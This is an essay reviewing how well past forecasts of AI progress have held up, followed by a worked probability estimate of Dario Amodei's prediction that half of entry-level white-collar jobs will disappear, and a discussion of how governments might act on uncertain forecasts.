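Ajeya Cotra came third of 421 people in the AI Digest survey, so her forecast for the following year deserves attention. On 14 January 2026 she predicted the longest 50% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The record was then about five hours. The trend since 2019, a little under two doublings a year, implied somewhat less than 20 hours. She set her median higher, at 24 hours, because growth might recently have sped up. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th was 40.

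Her colleagues at METR had similar expectations. A comment on the prediction-market page *Best AI time horizon by August 2026* reports a rough poll of about a dozen staff, who on average gave a 68% chance that the horizon would pass 16 hours during 2026 and a 29% chance that it would pass 32 hours. Cotra's percentiles imply roughly a one-in-three chance of passing 32 hours.

Cotra withdrew the forecast seven weeks later. METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, and agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months. With ten months left in the forecast period, she no longer found it very plausible that agents would still fail half the time on 24-hour tasks by its end. Her new guess was a time horizon of more than 100 hours, if it could be measured.

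Cotra doubted that anyone could, partly because the meaning of a time horizon becomes less clear for such long tasks. Several people can't usefully split an hour of debugging, but they can split a month-long project, so a year of work may consist of many shorter jobs. If that were entirely true, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could complete a project of any size by dividing it up. She thought this probably wouldn't fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months.

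Kinniment and colleagues published METR's latest measurements on 20 November. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, or roughly 40 hours. The success rate is presumably METR's usual 50%.

If so, the result is close to Cotra's original 80th percentile. Her January median was too low, but not seriously so, since one result in five should land above a well-calibrated forecaster's 80th percentile. Her March guess now looks too high. Going from 40 hours to 100 takes 1.3 doublings, or nearly five months at METR's recent pace, and less than one month of the year is left. Both conclusions are tentative because METR has added new tasks since January and the figure is approximate. But when Cotra publicly revised her forecast, saying she had been too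 cautious, she may have made it less accurate.

The panel's forecasts have been less accurate. If METR's 80% horizon is still about a fifth of its 50% horizon, the 80% horizon has already reached eight hours, the length the median expert forecast for 2030.

In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research called AGI before 2029 "substantially less likely" because 2025 had not brought the very fast progress he had thought possible. He reversed this update in 2026. He explained in a later Redwood Research post that one or two models above his expectations wouldn't have changed his view much, but the next models beat his expectations again. This is a sensible way to update, because a single model may beat expectations by luck.

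### Grading AI 2027

Lifland and Kokotajlo grade their AI 2027 scenario by its pace, with 100% meaning that events are happening on schedule. Their overall figure for 2025 was about 65%, but results for individual predictions varied widely. They had expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion predicted, while its valuation lagged behind the forecast. They also admit that the race between leading companies was closer than in the scenario.

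By August 2026 the figure had risen to between 70% and 90%, partly because of progress and partly because the team had removed old predictions from the calculation, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores on which they had done badly. In the same review, Lifland and colleagues called their section on mid-2026 "more of a miss". China had apparently not merged its AI projects into a national effort, and public concern about AI, as measured by a survey, had hardly changed. Leading companies' security was also weaker than the scenario assumed. But revenue was well above the forecast. The scenario had its top company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion, according to Todd.

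The scenario's worst grade, the 17% that Second Thoughts reported, was for how much AI speeds up research. One of its authors replied to Second Thoughts that this number measured the pace of change, not the size of the speed-up. It was low mainly because the authors had since reduced their estimate of the starting point in early 2025. The AI Futures Project explains that METR's study of programmers slowed down by AI had not yet appeared when they wrote the scenario. That is a fair explanation, but the original estimate was still wrong.

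By these grades, AI 2027 predicted faster progress than occurred on most things in its first 16 months, but was still closer to reality than most expert surveys. That is a good record for a scenario many people had dismissed as science fiction. However, the authors did the grading themselves, and the grades cover only the early part of the scenario. Its most dramatic predictions, about superintelligence and what it does, all concern 2027 or later.

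### Amodei and Musk

In March 2025 Dario Amodei said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. The AI Forecast Ledger counts this as a miss, and for code in general it clearly was one. In October Amodei replied that the prediction had come true inside Anthropic and at several companies it works with. He hadn't specified whose code he meant, so he could choose the most favourable case afterwards. A forecast about all programmers is much bolder than one about a company that makes a coding tool.

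In March 2025, Anthropic also told the US government to expect, in late 2026 or early 2027, AI that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines (Redwood Research, *What's up with Anthropic predicting*). AI's results in mathematics come close to this standard, but Anthropic has not said how to judge the other disciplines.

Elon Musk's record on dates is much worse. His prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 failed. A comment on *The case for AGI by 2030* points out that he has promised fully self-driving cars within about a year almost every year from 2015 to 2025. In 2023 he called himself "the boy who cried FSD", after Tesla's name for its self-driving software, and then predicted that the software would be better than a human driver by the end of that year.

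Todd suggests that, over the past 18 months, what AI company leaders said would happen in six months usually took between six and 18 months. This rule is useful for interpreting statements about what models can do, and it makes the leaders' record look better than the superforecasters'. It would have been a terrible guide to Musk's predictions about self-driving cars, because after a decade he was still saying they would arrive the next year.

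### Marcus and his lists

Gary Marcus's most quoted failures involve lists of questions that language models got wrong. In January 2020 he published easy problems that GPT-2 got wrong, and GPT-3 could soon solve most of them. He and the computer scientist Ernest Davis then found 15 that GPT-3 got wrong, and GPT-4 could solve most of those. In early 2025 he reported that ChatGPT made mistakes in tables of American states, but he had used the free version. A subscriber who gave the same questions to OpenAI's o1 didn't find those errors.

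In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, Marcus replies that solving a published example isn't the same as solving the general class of errors, especially since the examples may now be in the training data. This objection is reasonable, and people can test it with new variants of the examples. Humanity's First Exam does something similar, and even the best models it tested fail in ways that support Marcus's point that models are still inconsistent. But if he keeps the general claim whether or not models solve the examples, then the examples weren't evidence for it.

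Marcus also objects to being described as thinking AGI will never come. He says it will come, "just not soon", and that today's language models will not be enough. In the same reply he said he would bet a lot on the returns from these models diminishing "now or very soon". He didn't say how he would measure this, and progress since then has run against his prediction on almost every benchmark. Marcus could answer that newer systems combine language models with other tools, as he had long recommended. It would be easier to give him credit if he had said beforehand which results would count.

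Marcus's yearly predictions have done better. He made seven for 2024, including no massive advance, no robust solution to false answers and only modest profits, and judged them all correct himself. He was right about false answers. Whether OpenAI's first reasoning models, which appeared that autumn, were a "massive advance" depends on the meaning of "massive". He also correctly predicted, contradicting Musk, that there would be no AGI in 2025. He was badly wrong about mathematics. Todd reports that when Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted in July 2025 that progress would be dramatic, Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

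Marcus has also been willing to bet, which is to his credit. He offered Musk a $100,000 bet on whether AGI would exist by the end of 2029, but Musk did not accept. In 2024, Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, accepted a bet on ten hard tasks, such as writing a Pulitzer-quality book. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity, and otherwise Brundage gives $20,000. At those odds the bet is worthwhile for Marcus if he thinks he has more than a 9% chance of winning, so it is better evidence of Brundage's confidence than of Marcus's.

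### Test scores and the economy

Since 2021, forecasters have more often underestimated benchmark scores than overestimated them. The pattern appears in the Metaculus tournament, Steinhardt's contest, the existential-risk tournament and the expert panel. People who specialise in such measurements have also underestimated progress. One group used data up to April 2026 to predict that models answering without written reasoning could pass a seven-minute horizon by 2028. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, by the same group, now estimates that Astra's horizon is probably between 15 and 40 minutes.

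These underestimates don't justify raising every benchmark forecast. They overlap in time and largely share one cause, which is that language models improved faster than their earlier trend. The 2025 survey was close on most benchmarks and too high on SWE-bench Verified. It is better to check whether a forecaster used the recent trend or the older, slower one, and why, than to assume that everyone is too cautious.

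Forecasts about the economy should be assessed separately for each measure. AI companies' revenue has repeatedly beaten predictions. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and Todd says they passed $100 billion in July. Use at work was also a little higher than predicted. AI assisted 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, while most of the panel had expected 4%.

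Predictions that AI would soon affect jobs have done much worse. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. The number of radiologists in the US grew by 17% between 2014 and 2023. Hinton has since said that he meant only the reading of scans and was wrong about the timing but not the direction. The AI Forecast Ledger graded his prediction a miss based on employment. The prediction was about AI's ability, but his advice to stop training people made sense only if the jobs were going to disappear. The ledger also lists Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 as a miss.

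Most of the forecasters Todd reviewed correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Their success is only weak evidence about the next five years. But someone who forecasts early and widespread job losses can't cite a good record of predicting benchmark results as proof that they can predict employment.

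## A worked case: half of entry-level office jobs gone in five years

The best-known forecast of early and widespread job losses comes from Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and Shumer's essay brought it to a much larger audience. The forecast is a good test case because its deadline is only a few years away and researchers regularly publish data on the jobs it covers.

### What Amodei said

On 28 May 2025, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported Amodei's warning that AI "could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs" in the next one to five years and raise unemployment to 10–20%. The wording is the reporters' paraphrase of an interview. The article gives no probability and doesn't define an entry-level job.

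Later versions tended to drop the word "could". Amodei repeated the forecast in January 2026, in an essay and at Davos, and Fortune (2026) summarised it as a prediction that half of these jobs "will be eliminated". Shumer's essay did much the same. Repetition can also move a deadline unnoticed. Five years from the interview ends in May 2030, but five years from the January essay ends in 2031. The original deadline is fairer to use.

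Amodei's account of what will happen to workers has also changed, as Lichtenberg describes in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar* (2026). In May 2026 Amodei suggested that when AI does 90% of a job, people expand the remaining 10% and become far more productive. In June he said that lasting job losses might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". These statements imply opposite outcomes, so anyone scoring his accuracy has to choose one, and the version people quote is from 2025.

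### A version that can be scored

The claim needs a number that somebody publishes regularly. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* tracks employment by age and by exposure to AI, using records from the payroll company ADP. An occupation's exposure is an estimate of how far language models could automate its tasks. A forecast based on this data might read:

"In May 2030, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds employed in the two most AI-exposed fifths of occupations is at least 50% below its May 2025 level, and the number in the other three fifths has fallen by less than 20%."

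The condition about less-exposed jobs is meant to rule out a recession that hits young people in all kinds of work. Meeting it wouldn't prove that AI caused the fall. The number of young workers is also an imperfect measure of the number of entry-level jobs, since some people start office work at 40.

The forecaster should commit to a method as well as a data source. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), the researchers behind the dashboard, first gave a headline figure in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* of a 13% relative decline for July 2025. They now prefer a simpler measure, which gives 15% for that month and 19% for June 2026. Comparing the old 13% with the new 19% would overstate the change by half.

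Small surveys can be less reliable. *Employed full time*, a table in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED database, shows the number of American women working full time as travel agents falling from 79,000 in 2000 to 39,000 in 2006, then rising to 60,000 in 2007. A forecast that the number would halve would have looked right in 2006 and wrong a year later, probably because of sampling noise.

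### How fast occupations have shrunk

If employment falls by the same percentage each year and halves in five years, the yearly fall is:

1 − 0.5^(1/5) = 12.9%

Few occupations have come close to that for long. The following rates come from American data:

| Occupation or industry | Period | Total change | Change per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel agents | 2007–2012 | −34% | −8.0% |
| Travel-agency jobs | 2000–2005 | −32% | −7.5% |
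| Telemarketers | 2008–2018 | −51% | −6.9% |
| Computer programmers | 2008–2018 | −41% | −5.2% |
| Reservation and ticket agents | 1999–2009 | −36% | −4.3% |
| Typists | 2025–2035 (projected) | −34% | −4.1% |
| Telephone operators | 2025–2035 (projected) | −28% | −3.2% |
| *Halving in five years* | | *−50%* | *−12.9%* |

The counts of travel agents come from Skift, the travel-agency jobs from FRED, and the other historical figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The projections come from the Bureau's *Fastest declining occupations*, where typists have the steepest fall.

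These projections may be too mild. In 2008 the Bureau of Labor Statistics expected the number of programmers to fall by 3% over ten years and the number of telemarketers by 11%. They actually fell by 41% and 51%. The Bureau attributed most of the drop in programmers to offshoring and most of the drop in telemarketers to caller ID and "do not call" lists, so even these rates overstate the effect of automation.

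Travel agency employment did fall fast enough in some years to match the pace of Amodei's forecast. According to FRED, it fell by 15% in 2002 and 18% in 2009. But those years followed the September 11 attacks and the 2008 financial crisis, and jobs declined much more slowly in between. Employment took 13 years to halve from its 1997 peak. The attacks don't fully explain the 2002 drop, however. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that agencies' output fell by only 0.4% that year while working hours fell by 13.2%, so they were doing almost as much business with far less labour.

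Telephone operators are a better example of sudden automation. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) found that American cities' switch to dial telephones eliminated most of the operators' jobs held by young women. But cities switched at different times, so the national decline was more gradual than the local ones. AI might spread faster because a software company can sell the same product in every city at once.

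A broad count gives an even lower base rate. Of 669 occupations that the Bureau of Labor Statistics tracked from 1999 to 2018, only 21, which held 1% of all jobs, shrank by half or more per decade. Among occupations with more than 250,000 workers, those that shrank this fast held 0.3% of jobs. Amodei's forecast concerns millions of jobs in many occupations and requires their number to halve in five years, which is twice as fast. On this evidence alone, its probability should be well below 1%.

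One reason to start higher is that the Bureau's figures come from a calm period. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024) found that the American job market changed less between 1990 and 2017 than in any earlier period they measured, going back to 1880, and they see signs that change has since sped up.

Entry-level jobs can also disappear without anyone being fired. Suppose everyone enters an occupation at 22 and counts as entry-level for four years. If employers halve their hiring and keep it there, the number of entry-level workers halves within four years. If careers in that occupation last 40 years, the same cut reduces total employment by only about 1.25% a year. It is therefore much easier to imagine entry-level employment halving than a whole profession shrinking by half.

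### Young workers in exposed jobs

The payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues is the best evidence for Amodei's forecast. It follows between 3.5 and 5 million American workers at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the rest. The 19% is the gap between these two groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81), and almost half of it comes from growth in the less-exposed group.

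An 11% fall over 43 months is about 3.2% a year. If employment has declined steadily, it would now have to shrink by 15% to 16% a year, nearly five times as fast, to halve by May 2030. The gap has been widening slightly faster than 3.2% a year, but at its recent pace it would not reach 50% until about 2035.

Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by 4%. The decline among the young came mostly from less hiring, and it was concentrated in jobs where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them. AI would explain that pattern better than high interest rates or remote work would. The gap also remains when the researchers leave out technology firms and computer occupations.

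But Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI is the cause. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and some of the trends began before ChatGPT. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), they add that the gap is smaller in national surveys and that their estimates have become more sensitive to how they adjust for each firm's overall hiring. ADP's customers may not be typical. The study is strong evidence that something has gone wrong for these young workers and moderate evidence that AI is partly responsible.

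Amodei's head of economics, Peter McCrory, is sceptical of a larger effect. According to Lichtenberg, McCrory found that unemployment had not risen more among workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude than among others. He doesn't expect AI to make unemployment noticeably higher by mid-2027. His finding is compatible with the payroll data, because official statistics classify unemployed people by their last job. So a graduate who never gets a first job in an exposed occupation isn't counted among its unemployed, and one who works in a café instead isn't unemployed at all. McCrory also notes that hiring of young people in exposed jobs has softened.

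### Layoffs, call centres and unemployment

Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. The total is about 0.12% of American jobs. The count leaves out hiring freezes and jobs that companies don't refill, which account for most of the decline in the payroll study. It may include layoffs that companies would have made anyway, since blaming AI can sound better than admitting to weak sales.

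These attributions are weak evidence about timing. In a separate monthly count, employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 job cuts in May 2026 and only 1,265 in October, a 97% drop that cannot be explained by a change in AI's ability to replace people. Goldman's own model, which is meant to include lost hiring, put the net effect at about 11,000 jobs a month in June. That figure is more relevant than the layoff count, but it depends on Goldman's estimate of what employment would have been without AI.

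Goldman still expects much larger effects later. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports its estimate that AI could displace up to 9% of workers if it raises productivity by 15%. Goldman economist Joseph Briggs found that companies have automated routine jobs mostly during recessions. Across 25 occupations that earlier technologies disrupted, employment fell by an extra 4% over five years for each percentage point that national unemployment rose. A five-point rise, roughly what happened in 2008 and 2009, would therefore cut employment in such occupations by an extra 20%. Data showing little job loss in a growing economy are therefore weaker evidence against Amodei's forecast than they look. But even a severe recession on top of the current trend would probably not halve young people's employment in exposed jobs.

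AI should affect customer service jobs early. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* puts worldwide call-centre employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, a fall of about 2% a year. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment grew in step with other office work but fell behind after ChatGPT's launch. This comparison helps to rule out a general slump in office jobs, but it can't separate the effect of AI from the effects of better websites or of companies moving calls between countries.

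Local figures vary widely. Rogelberg's *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* reports that overseas call centres are still expanding quickly. But in Jamaica, outsourcing employment fell by a third in two years, or about 18% a year. At that rate, it would halve well within five years. The industry's leaders blame a hurricane, low productivity and a shortage of workers, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *20,000 outsourcing jobs lost, but AI not to blame, say experts* (2026). They have a reason to play down AI, but a small country can also lose an industry to competitors abroad.

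American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, far below the 10% to 20% in Amodei's forecast. That rules out mass unemployment so far, but the overall rate is a poor measure of how a few million young office workers are faring. It can also fall because people stop looking for work. In June it dipped to 4.2% mostly because 507,000 people did so, according to the Miami Herald. Job growth has been weak, and payrolls shrank by 6,000 in November, but Goldman Sachs attributes the slowdown that began in 2025 to uncertainty about tariffs and a sharp fall in immigration.

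If unemployment reaches 10%, that won't settle the argument either, because it has reached that level in three periods since 1948 (the early 1980s, 2009 and 2020) and AI caused none of them.

### A range of probabilities

Most of the probability depends on whether AI becomes much more capable soon. Amodei's forecast does too. In January he expected AI as capable as people within two years, and Fortune explains that he limits the losses to half because adoption will take time. A forecaster can therefore estimate the chance of such AI and the chance of a halving with and without it. The inputs here are judgements:

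| | Cautious | Middle | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can do most entry-level office work unsupervised by the end of 2028 | 15% | 30% | 50% |
| Jobs halve by May 2030 if it can | 5% | 12% | 25% |
| Jobs halve by May 2030 if it can't | 0.5% | 1% | 2% |
| **Overall chance of halving** | **1%** | **4%** | **14%** |

The middle column, for example, is 0.30 × 0.12 + 0.70 × 0.01 = 4.3%.

The aggressive estimate of 50% for capable AI is the midpoint of the AI Futures Project's range for AI that could automate all white-collar work before 2028. The cautious estimate of 15% is based more on slower expert forecasts and on Epoch AI's finding that no model met its standard for an employee on any task. Even if such AI arrives, a halving of entry-level office jobs remains unlikely, because employers might have less than 18 months to react before the deadline. Lichtenberg reports that only a quarter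 of American workplaces used AI at all in late 2026. But employers who expect the technology may stop hiring before it arrives.

A reasonable range for the probability is therefore 1% to 14%, with a central estimate of about 4%. The central estimate is more than four times what the history of occupations suggests, but far below what readers would infer from "will be eliminated". A smaller but still painful decline is much more likely. If employment of young people in exposed jobs kept falling at its current rate, it would end up about 15% lower.

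The yearly change in the dashboard's figure for young workers in exposed jobs is the most useful of several observations that could move the estimate before 2030. Suppose the figure falls by more than 10% during 2027, and that such a fall is 12 times as likely if employment is going to halve as if it isn't. The central estimate would rise from 4% to about 33%. If the figure is still falling by only 3% a year at the end of 2027, it would then have to fall by 22% a year to halve in time, and the estimate should drop below 1%.

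The estimate should also rise if the gap spreads to experienced workers, if national surveys begin to show it as clearly as ADP's data, or if AI starts to meet employers' standards on ordinary office tasks without supervision. It should fall if employers resume hiring young people in exposed jobs while their use of AI keeps growing.

### When a weak forecast is worth acting on

Axios quotes Amodei as answering people who accuse him of hype by asking, "what if they're right?" That is a fair question even about a forecast with a 4% chance of coming true, so it isn't evidence that his forecast is likely.

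Suppose a precaution costs *C* and would avoid a loss of *L*, which otherwise happens with probability *p*. Doing nothing has an expected cost of *p* × *L*. The precaution is worth buying when *C* is less than that, or:

*p* > *C* / *L*

If a student can spend $2,000 on a course that would avoid a $40,000 loss, the course is worthwhile at any probability above 5%.

The relevant probability is the student's own chance of losing the money, which differs from the chance that half the jobs disappear. Suppose there is a 4% chance that half the jobs disappear, in which case half of the students aiming for them lose the money, and a 16% chance of a smaller decline, in which case a quarter do. The student's risk is 0.04 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.25 = 6%, so the course is barely worth buying.

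The precaution also has to work. If it prevents the loss only half the time, it saves $20,000 on average and breaks even at a probability of 10%. Many precautions sold to worried people probably work less than half the time.

The size of the loss is just as uncertain. In October Goldman found that displaced workers were taking about five weeks longer to find a new job, with those aged 35 and older hit hardest (Lichtenberg 2026, *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*). Five weeks at the median American wage comes to about $4,900, so a $2,000 precaution against that loss is worth paying for if the loss is at least 41% likely. But the damage can last much longer. Feigenbaum and Gross found that a decade after automation, telephone operators were more likely than similar women to be in lower-paid work or to have stopped working. Someone who earns $5,000 a year less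 for ten years loses $50,000, which lowers the threshold to 4%.

The operators' experience also shows that automation may hurt different groups of workers in different cases. The women already working as operators suffered most, while younger women who would once have become operators found other work. So far AI seems to have hurt young people more, by making it harder for them to get hired.

Drastic steps are harder to justify by the same arithmetic. Abandoning a degree at a cost of $60,000 to avoid a $40,000 loss would not be worthwhile even if the loss were certain. If a precaution will still be available at the same price next year, waiting may also be better than acting now, because another year of payroll data could raise or lower the estimate substantially.

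The rule is easy to abuse, though, because anyone who claims that a loss would be enormous can make a tiny probability seem sufficient. A $2,000 precaution against a $40 million loss is justified even if the chance of the loss is only one in 20,000, and nobody can estimate the future of work that precisely. Exaggerating the loss therefore has the same effect as exaggerating its probability, so readers should ask for evidence of both.

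### Policy without agreed probabilities

This choice is harder for governments because they spend other people's money and can restrict what people do. RAND recommends planning for several possible futures without waiting for agreement on how likely each one is. Sarma and colleagues argue that preparing for a difficult scenario often produces tools that are useful in easier ones. They also point out that two officials with the same forecast may reasonably choose different policies because their aims, budgets and attitudes to risk differ.

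They think safety measures should follow what AI systems can do, while policies for workers can wait until effects are visible in the job market. That is a surprisingly cautious position on Amodei's forecast. It makes sense for unemployment benefits, which a government can increase quickly. It is less convincing for education, because a student who starts a four-year degree in 2026 will finish in 2030, when the forecast's five years end.

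Narayanan and Kapoor object to basing policy on such forecasts at all. In a 2024 essay about the risk of human extinction from AI, they argued that the published probabilities were too unreliable to guide governments, because there are no past cases to count and no accepted theory from which to calculate the risk. That leaves forecasters' judgement, and nobody can check its accuracy on an event that has never happened. They added that a government that limits people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine, which an expert's hunch does not provide.

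This is a strong objection to a ban or a heavy tax justified by someone's 14% estimate. It has less force against preparing for job losses, because occupations have shrunk many times before and new payroll data can prove a forecaster wrong within a year or two. The objection also doesn't apply to people who spend their own money on a precaution.

Defenders of forecasting can reply that a government that refuses to use a probability still has to decide whether to act. If it does nothing, it is treating the risk as too small to justify acting, and it should have to defend that judgement too. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that people who want to impose losses on others should carry more of the burden of proof. That seems right for restrictions on AI, but it doesn't settle how much a government should spend on people who lose their jobs.

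In practice, the two camps can agree on quite a lot. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that would do some good even if the risk proved negligible, and RAND wants plans that work across a range of futures. Wage insurance, one of the measures Amodei called for in June, could meet both standards. It pays workers part of the difference when they lose a job and have to take a worse-paid one, so it costs relatively little if few people are displaced.

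A legislature could pass such a scheme now and have it start automatically if, for example, employment of young people in exposed jobs falls by 10% in a year. Members would have to agree on the trigger but not on the probability of reaching it. A recession might set it off by mistake, but the money would still go to people who had lost income.
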